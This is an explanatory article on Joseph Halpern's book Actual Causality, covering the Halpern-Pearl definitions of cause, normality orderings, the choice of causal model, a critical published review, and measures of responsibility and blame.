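# Joseph Halpern's Actual Causality: cause, normality, responsibility, blame and explanation

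## What the book asks, and its definition of an actual cause

An actual cause is a particular event that brought about another particular event, as when a dropped match starts a forest fire. Lawyers look for actual causes when they assign liability, and programmers do so when they trace a failure. Philosophers have tried to define the relation since David Hume in the eighteenth century. In *Actual Causality*, Halpern (2016) gives a mathematical definition that aims to match ordinary usage and be useful to a jury or a programmer. The 240-page book is published by MIT Press and is free to read under a Creative Commons licence. The second of its eight chapters contains the definition of cause, which Halpern uses in later chapters to define degrees of responsibility and blame and to give an account of explanation.

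Joseph Halpern taught computer science at Cornell University from 1996. He recalled telling the economists at Princeton that he had a degree in mathematics, called himself a computer scientist, and was there to talk about a subject studied mainly by philosophers (quoted in The Cornell Daily Sun, *A Renaissance Man*, 2026). He was best known for his work on the mathematics of reasoning about knowledge, and a paper he wrote on that subject with Yoram Moses won both the Gödel Prize and the Dijkstra Prize (Computational Complexity, *Joe Halpern (1953-2026)*, 2026). He died of cancer on 13 February 2026, aged 72. His work on causes began as a collaboration with Judea Pearl of UCLA, and their definition is called the HP definition after their initials.

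### Particular events and the but-for test

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, starts from the distinction philosophers commonly draw between type causality and actual causality. Type causality concerns general statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer", while actual causality concerns particular events, as in the claim that David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer last year. The general statement can be true even if the claim about David is false, because something else may have caused his cancer. People mostly make claims of actual causation after the fact, as Hitchcock (2021) observes in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, and these claims matter most when moral responsibility or legal liability is at issue.

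The usual legal test for causation is the but-for test, which says that A was a cause of B if B would not have happened but for A. It works well unless there is a backup cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle was. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the test, yet we would clearly still say that she broke it. Philosophers call it preemption when one event brings about an outcome that a backup would otherwise have produced.

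David Lewis, the philosopher whose 1973 paper started most of the modern work on this, tried to handle preemption with chains, saying that A causes B if a series of but-for steps leads from A to B. Chains help if Billy sees Suzy throw and keeps hold of his own rock. The shattering then depends on Suzy's rock being in the air, since by that point Billy has already decided not to throw, and the rock's being in the air depends on her throw. But Hitchcock notes that adding steps doesn't help when both rocks are flying. The shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's rock at any point on its path, because Billy's is right behind and would shatter the bottle anyway.

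Another repair is to suppose that Billy doesn't throw, in which case the outcome depends on Suzy's throw. But supposing instead that Suzy doesn't throw makes Billy's throw a cause too. A definition therefore has to specify which suppositions the but-for test allows, and the three versions of the HP definition do this differently.

### Causal models

All three versions define causes relative to a causal model, a set of variables with equations connecting them. Factors outside the model determine the values of the exogenous variables, and each endogenous variable has an equation that determines its value. For a forest fire, the endogenous variables might be L (lightning strikes), MD (an arsonist drops a lit match) and FF (the forest burns), each with value 1 for yes and 0 for no. One exogenous variable U = (i, j) can stand for whatever makes the lightning strike and the arsonist act, with equations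 L = i and MD = j. A third equation gives FF in terms of L and MD. A context is an assignment of values to all the exogenous variables, so in the context (1, 1) lightning strikes and the arsonist drops a lit match.

Formally, a model M is a pair (S, F). The signature S lists the exogenous variables, the endogenous variables and the possible values of each. F contains a function for each endogenous variable X that takes the values of all the other variables and returns a value for X. Halpern considers acyclic models, in which one can order the endogenous variables so that none depends on a later one. Given a context, computing the variables in this order gives each exactly one value.

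An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation and leaving the other equations alone. Unlike an equation in ordinary algebra, the structural equation X = U + Y assigns a value to X, as a line of a program would, and we cannot rearrange it to compute Y from X. If someone puts out the forest fire by hand, FF becomes 0, but the lightning has still struck.

The notation (M, u) ⊨ φ means that the statement φ is true in model M and context u. (M, u) ⊨ [Y ← y]φ means that φ is true in that model and context after an intervention that sets Y to y.

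In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2001) define causes using equations that already encode causal knowledge. They acknowledge this but deny that it makes the definition circular, because they are not trying to reduce causation to something else. They take general knowledge, such as that lightning can start fires, and ask what it implies about a single case, such as whether lightning started the fire of 10 June 2000.

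### The modified definition

Halpern's preferred version is the one from 2015, known as the modified HP definition. A candidate cause has the form X = x, where X may be one variable or several, so that a cause can be a conjunction of events. The outcome φ can be any combination of events using "and", "or" and "not". Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in model M and context u if three conditions hold:

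- AC1. (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. Both the candidate cause and the outcome actually happen.
- AC2. There is a set W of endogenous variables, with actual values w in context u, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. Change the candidate cause, hold the variables in W at the values they actually had, and the outcome no longer happens.
- AC3. X is minimal. No strict subset of X, with its actual values, satisfies AC1 and AC2.

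AC2, the main condition, is a but-for test with the variables in W held at their actual values. If W is empty, it is the ordinary but-for test. AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. The triple (W, w, x′) that makes AC2 true is called a witness. When a cause is a conjunction, each event in it is called part of a cause.

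Now the rocks. Let ST and BT stand for "Suzy throws" and "Billy throws", and BS for "the bottle shatters". A model with only these variables and the equation BS = ST ∨ BT (∨ for "or") is no good, because Suzy and Billy play identical roles in it and no definition could tell them apart. What singles out Suzy is that her rock hit. So Halpern and Pearl add SH for "Suzy's rock hits the bottle" and BH for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle". The context fixes ST and BT, both at 1, and the remaining equations (with ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not") are:

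- SH = ST
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
- BS = SH ∨ BH

In the actual course of events, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. If ST is set to 0 with nothing frozen, SH becomes 0, so BH becomes 1 and the bottle still shatters, and the but-for test fails as before. But if W contains BH, frozen at its actual value of 0, then setting ST to 0 makes SH = 0 while BH stays at 0, so BS = 0. AC2 holds, and Suzy's throw is a cause.

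Billy's throw fails AC2 because the bottle shatters whichever variables are frozen. Setting BT to 0 leaves ST and SH at 1 whether or not they are frozen, and SH = 1 is enough to shatter the bottle. Billy's throw is not part of a larger cause either. Any conjunction whose change saves the bottle must include ST = 1, SH = 1 or the shattering itself. Each of these satisfies AC2 alone, so AC3 rules out any conjunction that adds Billy's throw to them.

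The frozen situation may seem peculiar, because Billy throws with perfect aim at an intact bottle and somehow misses. Halpern replies, in effect, that people already argue this way. When asked why Suzy is to blame and Billy isn't, they point out that her rock hit and his didn't. Freezing BH at 0 keeps fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit. The equation for BH assumes that Suzy's rock arrives first, but a modeller who dislikes building this in can let the context determine who hits first, and the analysis gives the same result.

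### The earlier versions and the loaded gun

The original definition of 2001 was more liberal about suppositions, because its version of AC2 let the variables in W take any values, actual or not. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, one could suppose that Billy doesn't throw. This freedom alone would count far too many things as causes, so Halpern and Pearl added a second clause. Let Z be all the endogenous variables outside W. The outcome φ must still occur when the candidate cause X has its actual value x and W has the supposed values w, whichever variables in Z one resets to their actual values. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z]φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z gives the actual values.

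This clause rules out Billy's throw as a cause. If Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and BH (whether Billy's rock hits the bottle) is reset to its actual value of 0, the bottle survives, so the clause isn't satisfied.

Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a problem case for the original definition. A prisoner can die in two ways. Either B fires a gun that A has loaded, or C loads and fires his own gun. If D stands for the prisoner's death, then D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C. In fact, A loads B's gun, B doesn't fire, and C shoots the prisoner. C's shot is obviously a cause of the death, and it seems absurd to say that A's loading a gun nobody fired was also a cause. But it was a cause under the original definition. Let W consist of B and C, with B = 1 and C = 0, so that B shoots and C does not. Then the prisoner dies if A loads the gun and lives if A doesn't, and resetting the other variables doesn't change this.

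Halpern and Pearl (2000), in *Causes and Explanations*, a longer paper under the same title whose 2005 revision contains the updated definition, closed this gap by strengthening the second clause. The outcome must now survive even if one sets only some of the variables in W to their supposed values and lets the rest run as they actually did:

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

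In the prisoner example, if we set C to 0 and leave B unchanged, B doesn't shoot and the prisoner lives, so A's loading of the gun no longer counts as a cause.

It is debatable whether the change was necessary. Hitchcock thinks the 2001 definition still works if the model has one more variable, much as the rock story needed SH and BH. To see that this works, let F stand for "B's gun fires a bullet", with F = A ∧ B and D = F ∨ C. If we again suppose that B shoots and C does not, but reset F to its actual value of 0, the prisoner lives. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) proved more generally that one can always add variables to get a model in which the 2001 definition works.

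By then the updated definition also had counterexamples. In one by Brad Weslake, a lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and it lights if at least two switches are in the same position. Switch A is at 1, and switches B and C are both at −1. The lamp is on because B and C match, and A has nothing to do with it. But if B had been at 1, the lamp would be on with A at 1 and off with A at 0. The second clause permits this change to B, so A's position qualifies as a cause. Halpern and others could handle examples like this either by adding variables or by taking into account what is normal. In 2015 Halpern wrote that these approaches "do not always seem so satisfactory".

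Halpern's alternative was to return to the suppositions and allow only actual values. If we hold B and C at their actual values, the lamp is on whatever A does. The prisoner also dies whatever A does, whether we hold C's shot fixed or leave it alone. The second clause becomes redundant too, because setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing.

Halpern and Pearl had already considered this restriction in 2001. They noted that it would make the second clause hold automatically, but rejected it because they thought some causes can be detected only when variables are set to values they didn't actually have. The 2015 definition therefore reverses a deliberate choice, and this raises the question of how it handles the cases that motivated that choice.

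### When either event would have been enough

In the conjunctive version of the forest-fire example, lightning strikes (L), an arsonist drops a match (MD), and the forest burns (FF). The fire needs both, so FF = L ∧ MD. If either had not happened, the forest would not have burned. Each is therefore a but-for cause, and all three definitions count it as a cause.

In the disjunctive version, either the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, so FF = L ∨ MD. Both occur, so the fire is overdetermined. Under the original and updated definitions, the lightning is still a cause, because one can suppose that the arsonist dropped no match. That supposition isn't allowed under the modified definition, because he did drop one. Whether MD is held at 1 or left alone, the fire still burns without the lightning, so L = 1 is not a cause. By the same argument, neither is MD = 1. The conjunction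 L = 1 ∧ MD = 1 is a cause because changing both values prevents the fire, and it is minimal because changing only one does not. The lightning and the match are therefore each only part of a cause.

Hitchcock reports that when two rocks hit a window at the same instant, most people call both throws causes, though he allows that they may be parts of a joint cause. Halpern sees merit in both the older definitions and the modified one. The older definitions agree with the way people talk, but they count lightning and match as causes in both the disjunctive and the conjunctive fire. The modified definition can tell the two fires apart. He suggests that what we call causes in ordinary language often correspond to parts of causes in the modified definition. That seems a fair trade, but anyone who applies the definition has to distinguish causes from parts of causes, since something that is not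 a cause may still be involved.

An election with eleven voters illustrates the same point with larger numbers. If Andy wins 6–5, each vote for him is a cause of the victory under all the definitions. If he wins 11–0, no single vote is a cause under the modified definition. Fang (2018) explains in *The HP Definition of Actual Causality* that any six of the votes together are a cause. Each vote is therefore part of many causes.

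Halpern proved that if X = x is part of a cause of φ under the modified definition, then X = x is a cause of φ under both the original and the updated definitions. The disjunctive fire, where lightning and match together are a cause under the modified definition, illustrates the proof. To show that lightning alone is a cause in the older sense, we move the match into W and set it to 0, the value it took when both events changed. If the older second clause then failed, some smaller conjunction would have satisfied AC2, and the original pair would not have been minimal. The converse is false. Loading the unfired gun is a cause under the original definition, and switch A's position is a cause under the updated one, but neither is part of a cause under the modified definition.

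### How hard it is to decide, and whether the definition is right

Restricting the suppositions also makes causes easier to compute. Halpern showed that under the modified definition, deciding whether a candidate is a cause of an outcome in a given model and context is D₁ᴾ-complete, meaning that the problem is in the class D₁ᴾ and no other problem in that class is harder. Roughly, it combines two searches. Checking AC2 is in NP, the class of problems where a yes answer comes with evidence that a machine can check quickly, in this case a witness. Checking AC3 is in co-NP, where a no answer comes with such evidence, in this case a smaller conjunction that already satisfies AC2.

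AC3 holds trivially for single-event causes, and deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Halpern's proof turns the question about formulas into one about causes. Given a formula ψ with variables X₁ to Xₙ, build a model in which each of these copies a variable X₀, and the outcome is Y = X₀ ∧ ψ. All variables start at 0. Then X₀ = 0 is a cause of Y = 0 exactly if one can make ψ true by freezing some of the Xᵢ at 0 and letting the others switch to 1 along with X₀. Choosing which variables to freeze is therefore the same as finding values that make ψ true.

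The updated definition is D₂ᴾ-complete, one level higher. Halpern credits this result to a 2014 paper he wrote with Gadi Aleksandrowicz, Hana Chockler and Alexander Ivrii. The extra difficulty arises because, after finding a promising supposition, the computer still has to search through every subset of W and of Z to check the second clause. These are all worst-case results. Even the modified definition has no polynomial-time procedure unless P = NP, but models as small as the ones above can be checked by hand.

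Halpern did not think that anything could prove the definition correct. He wrote in 2015 that he would ideally prove a theorem that some variant of the HP definition is the "right" one, but that he knew "of no way to argue convincingly" for that. The most one can do is show that a definition is useful. As a first step, he proved that every single-event but-for cause is a cause under all three versions, so they can only disagree about harder cases. Those cases have to serve as the evidence, and not all of them favour the definition. Hitchcock thinks that none of Pearl's definitions, and no later definition, captures people's judgements perfectly. The verdicts also depend on the modeller's choice of variables and, once Halpern adds normality, on which situations count as normal. Halpern and Pearl call the dependence on the model "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it moves the argument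 to which model describes the situation better, which they point out is what people argue about in court.

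## Normality, the choice of model, and the main published review

A camper drops a match and a forest burns down. The fire would not have happened without the match or without oxygen in the air, so both pass the but-for test, but hardly anyone would call the oxygen a cause. The equations can't explain the difference, because the fire depends on both in the same way. In the third chapter of *Actual Causality*, Halpern therefore adds a ranking of situations by how normal they are. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, connect the idea to an observation by the psychologists Kahneman and Miller. When people imagine that an event hadn't happened, they tend to change something exceptional about what led to it rather than something routine.

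### A ranking of worlds

A world here is an assignment of values to all the endogenous variables. The modeller supplies a normality ordering ⪰, where s ⪰ s′ means that world s is at least as normal as world s′. The ordering is transitive but may be partial. Halpern explains that if two worlds are incomparable, the agent isn't prepared to call either more normal or to call them equally normal. A world can be normal because it is statistically common, because one would expect it by default, or because people in it do what morality or the law requires.

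Let s be the actual world, and let s* be the witness world, which results from changing the candidate cause to x′ while holding W at w. AC2 then has an extra requirement:

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ, and s* ⪰ s.

A witness now counts only if its world is at least as normal as the actual one. To show that the oxygen caused the fire, one has to imagine a forest without oxygen, which is far less normal than what happened, so the oxygen no longer counts as a cause. The match remains a cause because one only has to imagine a camper who doesn't drop it.

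The same requirement limits causation by omission. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a hospital with 100 doctors, one of whom is assigned to a patient but forgets to treat him, and the patient is still sick the next day. Any of the other 99 could also have cured him, so all 100 omissions pass the but-for test. Halpern and Hitchcock give each world a number, with higher numbers for less normal worlds. The actual world, where no doctor treats the patient, gets 2. The world where the assigned doctor treats him gets 1, and a world where another doctor steps in gets 3, so only the assigned doctor's omission is still a cause.

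Normality can also separate two stories that have the same equations. Suppose an assassin has poison but decides not to use it. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee of the intended victim, who drinks it and survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival. Let A stand for "the assassin refrains", B for "the bodyguard adds the antidote" and VS for "the victim survives". Then VS = A ∨ B, which has the same form as the equation for a fire that either lightning or a match could start. The modified definition therefore makes A = 1 ∧ B = 1 a cause, and the antidote is part of it. In the witness world, the coffee contains poison and no antidote. Poisoning coffee is less normal than not poisoning it, so the normality requirement rules out the conjunction, and the antidote is no longer part of a cause.

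In a harder variant, the assassin poisons the coffee only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good, so A = ¬B. Without the antidote, the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee, and the victim would still have lived. But if we hold A at its actual value of 0 (poisoned) and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival under the modified definition.

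Whether normality helps here depends on the ordering. For the simpler story, Halpern and Hitchcock suggest ranks that go up by one for poison and by one for antidote. The witness world, with poison alone, then has rank 1 and the actual world has rank 2, so the witness world is more normal and the antidote is still a cause. To avoid this, the modeller has to rank poison without antidote as less normal than poison with antidote, on the grounds that this assassin never uses one without the other. That seems reasonable, but it differs from the ordering that suited the simpler story.

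### Better and worse causes

The requirement gives an odd result when everything goes as it should. A gardener waters her plants and they live. A world where she neglects them is less normal than the actual one, so her watering is not a cause of their survival. Halpern noticed this and proposed graded causation, which drops the requirement, keeps every cause that meets the plain definition, and ranks them. A witness world is the best witness for a cause if no other witness world for it is more normal. One cause is better than another if its best witness is more normal. A neglected garden is more normal than one without sunlight or without nutrients in the soil, so the watering is the best cause.

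Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, suggest that when people speak of "the" cause, they mean the best one. They also use normality to explain why people who agree on the facts can disagree about causes. In one example, a homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, the neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and the flowers die. Some philosophers count the weather as a cause but not the neighbour's negligence, and others disagree. These philosophers can accept the same equations and differ only in what they consider normal.

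Experimental evidence suggests that norms affect these judgements. In a 2008 study that Halpern and Hitchcock describe, Knobe and Fraser told people about a department that let administrative assistants take pens from its office but prohibited professors from taking them. People were more likely to name a professor's taking a pen as a cause than an assistant's, even when the situation was otherwise similar. Graded causation gives the same result. Suppose the office runs out of pens because one professor and one assistant each took one, so that each act is a but-for cause. In the witness world for the professor's act, he follows the policy. In the witness world for the assistant's act, she passes up a pen she was allowed to take and he still breaks the rule. The first world is more normal, so the professor's act is the better cause.

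Another 2008 study, by Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong, found that people with different moral views about abortion could reach different judgements about what caused a miscarriage. So normality seems to describe how people judge causes, but it leaves open whose norms a court should use.

### Variables for how it happened

Chapter 4 of the book is about the choice of model. In the earlier fire example, lightning and a match both occurred, either was enough, and each is only part of a cause. We can add three variables for how the fire started: by lightning alone (L ∧ ¬MD), by the match alone (¬L ∧ MD), or by both (L ∧ MD). The forest burns if any of the three is 1, which is exactly when it burned before. But if we hold "match alone" at its actual value of 0 and take away the lightning, the other two variables are also 0 and there is no fire, so the lightning is a cause by itself in the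 new model.

A more striking case is Weslake's lamp, which lights if at least two of three switches are in the same position. Switch A is at 1 and switches B and C are at −1, and A's position is not a cause of the light. Halpern points out that one could equally say the lamp lights if no switch is at −1, no switch is at 0, or no switch is at 1. The two descriptions agree for every setting.

Suppose we add a variable for each clause of the second description. Only "no switch is at 0" is true. If we move A to 0 and hold the other two variables at their actual value of 0, the lamp goes out, so A's position is a cause. If we instead add variables for "at least two switches are at −1" and so on, A's position is not a cause, because B and C are still at −1 wherever A is. Halpern thinks this difference is right, since people's intuitions about the two descriptions also differ. His variables describe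 a mechanism and need not correspond to any physical part, but anyone who adds one must be able to make sense of intervening on it, for instance as a faulty connection.

Adding a variable can also help with the bodyguard example. Let PN stand for "the antidote neutralises poison", with PN = ¬A ∧ B and VS = A ∨ PN. In the original story, PN is 0. If we hold PN at 0 and let the assassin use his poison, the victim dies. The assassin's restraint is then a cause by itself, and the antidote is no longer part of a cause. Halpern called this arguably the better solution. He kept normality anyway, partly because he had no proof that extra variables can always replace it.

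### Whether the verdict settles down

Some additions are plainly illegitimate. Giving Billy's throw a second route to the bottle makes it a cause, but it also changes the story. Halpern guards against this by requiring the new model M′ to be a conservative extension of the original model M. M′ must have the same exogenous variables as M and include all of M's endogenous variables. For every context, every endogenous variable X of M and every setting of M's other endogenous variables, X must also take the same value in both models. All the additions above pass this test except Billy's second route.

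Halpern proved that adding detail to a model need not settle whether one event causes another. Under the updated definition, there is an infinite sequence of models, each a conservative extension of the last, in which one event alternates between being a cause of another and not being one.

The modified definition gives more stable verdicts for single events. A single event that is a cause stays a cause in any conservative extension, because the extension preserves every statement about the old variables, including the one that satisfied AC2. An event that is only part of a cause can lose that status and regain it. In the bodyguard example, adding PN stopped the antidote from being part of a cause. If the model then gains a second potential assassin, who also refrains, and the victim must survive both, the antidote is again part of a cause, together with the second assassin's restraint. Adding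 a second neutralisation variable removes that status, adding a third assassin restores it, and so on.

Halpern answers that new variables of this kind matter only in very abnormal circumstances. He assumes that if a new variable in some world departs from the value its equation gives in the actual context, that world is not at least as normal as the actual one. He then proves that, under the updated definition with the normality requirement, a single event that is not a cause cannot become one. A conjunction can become one, but no candidate can go from cause to non-cause and back again. He admits that the assumption is "clearly quite a strong one", but argues that the variables we leave out usually take their expected values.

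The assumption fits badly with the modified definition. Under the updated definition, we can show that Suzy's throw broke the bottle by supposing that Billy doesn't throw, so his rock misses, as its equation requires. Under the modified definition, Billy has to throw, and we hold fixed that his rock misses, which violates its equation. If that violation is abnormal, Suzy's throw is no longer a cause.

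### Arguing about models

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2018), Halpern repeats that a dispute over causes should become a dispute over models. Halpern and Hitchcock themselves raise the worry that a modeller can then get any verdict they want. A modeller can deny that A caused B by ranking the actual world as more normal than every world that could serve as a witness. A modeller can also abuse variables to make an unrelated event a cause. Suppose A and B are unrelated events that both happened. The modeller adds a variable N that copies A, and lets B fail only if A is absent and N is present. This is a conservative extension, because N differs from A only if someone intervenes. But if we keep N present and remove A, B fails, so A now counts as a cause of B.

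This second trick is constrained because, as Halpern and Hitchcock maintain, the world determines the equations once the modeller has chosen the variables. So whoever adds N must show that B would fail if A were absent and N present, and an opponent can test that. Halpern and Hitchcock also give rules for choosing variables. For instance, a model should not have separate variables for "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly", because no intervention could make the second true and the first false.

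Nobody can test a normality ordering in the same way. Halpern and Hitchcock look to psychology and the law for standards. If a seat belt breaks and someone dies, a court can judge the belt a cause of the death if it fell below the legal standard, but will blame the circumstances of the accident if the belt met the standard and broke under extreme force. A settled standard helps, but they don't expect such considerations to single out one ordering in every case.

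*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) abstracts the definition so that it applies to any model in which counterfactuals are defined. The definition no longer requires structural equations, but someone still has to choose the model.

### The review by Rosenberg and Glymour

In their *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* review, *Joseph Y. Halpern's Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour (2018) call the modified definition clean and unambiguous. They fault it for not counting a henchman who shoots alongside his gang leader as a cause, but their main complaint is that normality makes the definition worse.

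The reviewers start with Suzy's throw. In its witness world, Billy throws with perfect aim and still misses, which looks abnormal. If it is, the normality requirement excludes that world, and the cause becomes the conjunction of the two throws. Halpern reaches the same conclusion in the book and calls it inappropriate. He replies that the witness world "does not seem so abnormal", even if it is abnormal for Billy to miss when we presume him accurate. The reviewers compare this reply to arguing that p is true because one needs it to be.

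The objection stands in this case, although Halpern's reply has a basis in his formalism. The ordering ranks worlds without regard to the context, and a rock that misses is not strange in general, so Halpern can choose an ordering that keeps Suzy as a cause. But the story stipulates that Billy doesn't miss, and it is hard to see a reason for choosing that ordering other than that it keeps Suzy as a cause.

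n this case the objection stands.

Rosenberg and Glymour think that graded causation also fails in the Suzy example. The most normal witness is a world where neither child throws, and they conclude that the two throws together rank highest. This seems to be a mistake, because graded causation ranks only the causes that the plain definition has already found. Suzy's throw is one of them, so AC3 excludes the conjunction before the ranking starts. Her throw may get a low grade, but Billy's isn't in the ranking.

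Halpern's next proposal is to compare sets of contexts instead of single worlds. Write ⟦ψ⟧ for the set of contexts in which ψ is true. The requirement becomes

⟦X = x′ ∧ W = w ∧ ¬φ⟧ ⪰ ⟦X = x ∧ φ⟧.

For Suzy, the set on the left contains the contexts where she doesn't throw, Billy's rock doesn't hit and the bottle survives. In some of these, Billy never throws, which is ordinary. The reviewers object that if we also hold Billy's throw fixed, only the abnormal contexts where he throws and misses are left. But the witness only requires us to hold fixed that his rock didn't hit.

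Their other objection is stronger. If sets are ranked by probability, Suzy's throw is a cause only if Billy probably doesn't throw or is a bad shot. Halpern considers replacing Billy with a rock-throwing machine and says its failure to throw or hit may be unlikely without being "all that abnormal". The reviewers see a contradiction, because he also requires the witness set to be "at least as likely" as the actual one. His partial defence is that one set should rank above another only if it is much more probable. But he doesn't say how much more, and the defence doesn't work for a machine that almost never fails.

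Halpern's last repair comes from a case that he admits his earlier proposals can't handle. A and B each control a switch, and a bulb lights if both switches are in the same position. A goes first, and B, who wants the light on, copies A. Halpern's intuition is that B's action caused the light and A's did not. The modified definition counts both as causes, because the bulb would be off if B had chosen the other position, and also if A had done so while B's switch was held where it was. Halpern now compares how far each witness departs from the actual world. B's witness departs less, because only B behaves differently in it, while in A's witness A behaves differently and B also fails to copy A. B's action is therefore the better cause.

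Rosenberg and Glymour reply that this reverses the idea behind the modified definition. Holding a variable at its actual value now counts as an intervention, so a witness ranks lower the more it agrees with what happened. That is slightly overstated, because holding a variable at a value it would have taken anyway carries no penalty. But AC2 needs to hold a variable only when its equation would otherwise change its value, so the penalty falls on exactly the witnesses that distinguish the modified definition from the but-for test, including Suzy's.

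They add that removing the oxygen from a forest and stopping the camper from dropping a match each take one intervention, so counting interventions doesn't distinguish them. Halpern can answer this objection because he compares changes in normality, and removing the oxygen is a far bigger change. But he gives no rule for weighing the number of interventions against how abnormal each one is.

The reviewers conclude that the book leaves readers with an imperfect definition and "a set of ad hoc corrections, none of them satisfactory". They hope courts never use the theory. They still write that the book "deserves to become a standard but not an icon", and they recommend it for its examples and the difficulties it brings out.

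The review in zbMATH, a database of mathematics reviews, summarises the book chapter by chapter and raises no objections. It emphasises Halpern's view that there is no single correct model or definition, and that sensible people may reach different causal judgements because they choose different models.

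## Responsibility, blame and explanation

Under all three HP definitions, an event either is a cause or isn't, but a voter whose candidate won 11–0 seems less responsible for the victory than one whose candidate won 6–5. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern built a measure of responsibility on the definition of cause to capture this difference. Halpern adapted it to the modified definition in chapter 6 of *Actual Causality*.

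### Degrees of responsibility

In the 2004 version, A's degree of responsibility for B is 0 if A is not a cause of B. Otherwise it is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to other variables after which B depends on A. If a candidate wins 6–5, each winning vote is decisive, so N is 0 and each of the winner's voters has degree 1. At 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides before any remaining vote is decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. At 1001–0, the degree falls to 1/501.

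This count relies on changing other variables, which the modified definition doesn't allow, so Halpern needed a different count for the book, in a section he titled "A Naive Definition of Responsibility". An event that is not part of any cause has degree 0. If it is part of a cause X = x with witness (W, w, x′), its degree is 1/k, where

k = |X| + |W|

is the number of events in the cause plus the number of variables held fixed. If there are several such causes or witnesses, one uses the smallest k. At 11–0, where a cause consists of six votes and nothing has to be held fixed, each vote again has degree 1/6, and at 6–5 each winning vote again has degree 1.

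The two counts differ when a witness holds a variable fixed at its actual value. To show that Suzy's throw shattered the bottle, we hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit it. Holding that variable fixed doesn't change its value, so the 2004 count gives Suzy degree 1. The book's count includes the fixed variable and gives her 1/2. Chockler and Halpern could also get 1/2, but only by ruling out the situation where Billy throws and misses. The book's count is also more stable when detail is added to a model. When either lightning or a match could start a fire, both counts give the lightning 1/2. If we add a variable for "the match alone started the fire" and hold it at 0, the 2004 count gives the lightning 1, while the book's count still gives it 1/2.

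These degrees need not add up to 1, so one can't simply use them to divide a bill. The eleven voters at 11–0 have degrees that add up to 11/6, and the six winners at 6–5 have degrees that add up to 6. Even when the degrees do add up to 1, they may not match legal liability. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle together and either would have broken it, each child has degree 1/2. Chockler and Halpern point out that under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, the owner can still recover the full $100 from Suzy, rather than $50, if Billy can't pay.

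The measure is also crude, since a voter has degree 1 in both a 1–0 election and a 100–99 election, though in the second he might reasonably say that he wasn't the only one responsible. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also suggest giving variables weights, with the example of a porch that collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. The weighted degree is wt(X)/(wt(W) + wt(X)), where W is the lightest set of variables that satisfies AC2. They say the porch can bear 999 pounds and that the unweighted degrees are 1/2 each, which looks like a slip. Such a porch collapses only under both loads, so each person has degree 1 with or without weights. The example works if the porch can bear only 50 pounds, which makes the weighted degrees 0.9 and 0.1.

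Halpern cites a 2010 study by Gerstenberg and Lagnado as evidence that people judge responsibility using something like the 2004 procedure. In 2012, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado argued that people also consider how many ways there are to make an event critical. In their three experiments, people assigned blame for a team's loss. Some team members were complements, who both had to succeed for either to contribute, and others were substitutes, only one of whom had to succeed. A player who failed got more blame if a complementary teammate had succeeded than if a substitute had.

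Halpern thought a small modification could accommodate this result, and he sketched a variant that counts the ways a voter's block can become decisive. Suppose one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, both support the winner, and each can split his votes. The smaller voter's block becomes decisive if the larger voter gives the winner 3, 4 or 5 votes. Those are three of the eight possible changes, so the smaller voter's degree of responsibility would be 3/8 instead of 1/2. Halpern had not worked out the variant's consequences.

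### Blame and what the agent knew

Degrees of responsibility assume that we know the equations and the context. An agent deciding what to do may know neither. Chockler and Halpern represent the agent's epistemic state by a set K of pairs (M, u), each a causal model with a context, and a probability Pr on them. The degree of blame for setting X to x, when the outcome is φ, is the expected degree of responsibility:

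Σ dr((M with X ← x, u), X = x, φ) · Pr(M, u), summed over the pairs in K.

A firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows who it is. They all shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0. But each of them thought there was a 1/10 chance that he had the live bullets, so each has degree of blame 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullets had been sure that he was firing blanks, his degree of blame would be 0 and his degree of responsibility would still be 1.

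The degree of blame also depends on whose beliefs are used, and from what time. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is fatal to people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's blame is 0 relative to what she believed when she gave the drug. A lawyer might reply that the side effect is well documented and that she should have checked the patient's blood pressure, which makes her blame high relative to what she should have believed. One can also use her beliefs after the death, when she has more reason to suspect the drug. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated each of these three epistemic states as relevant.

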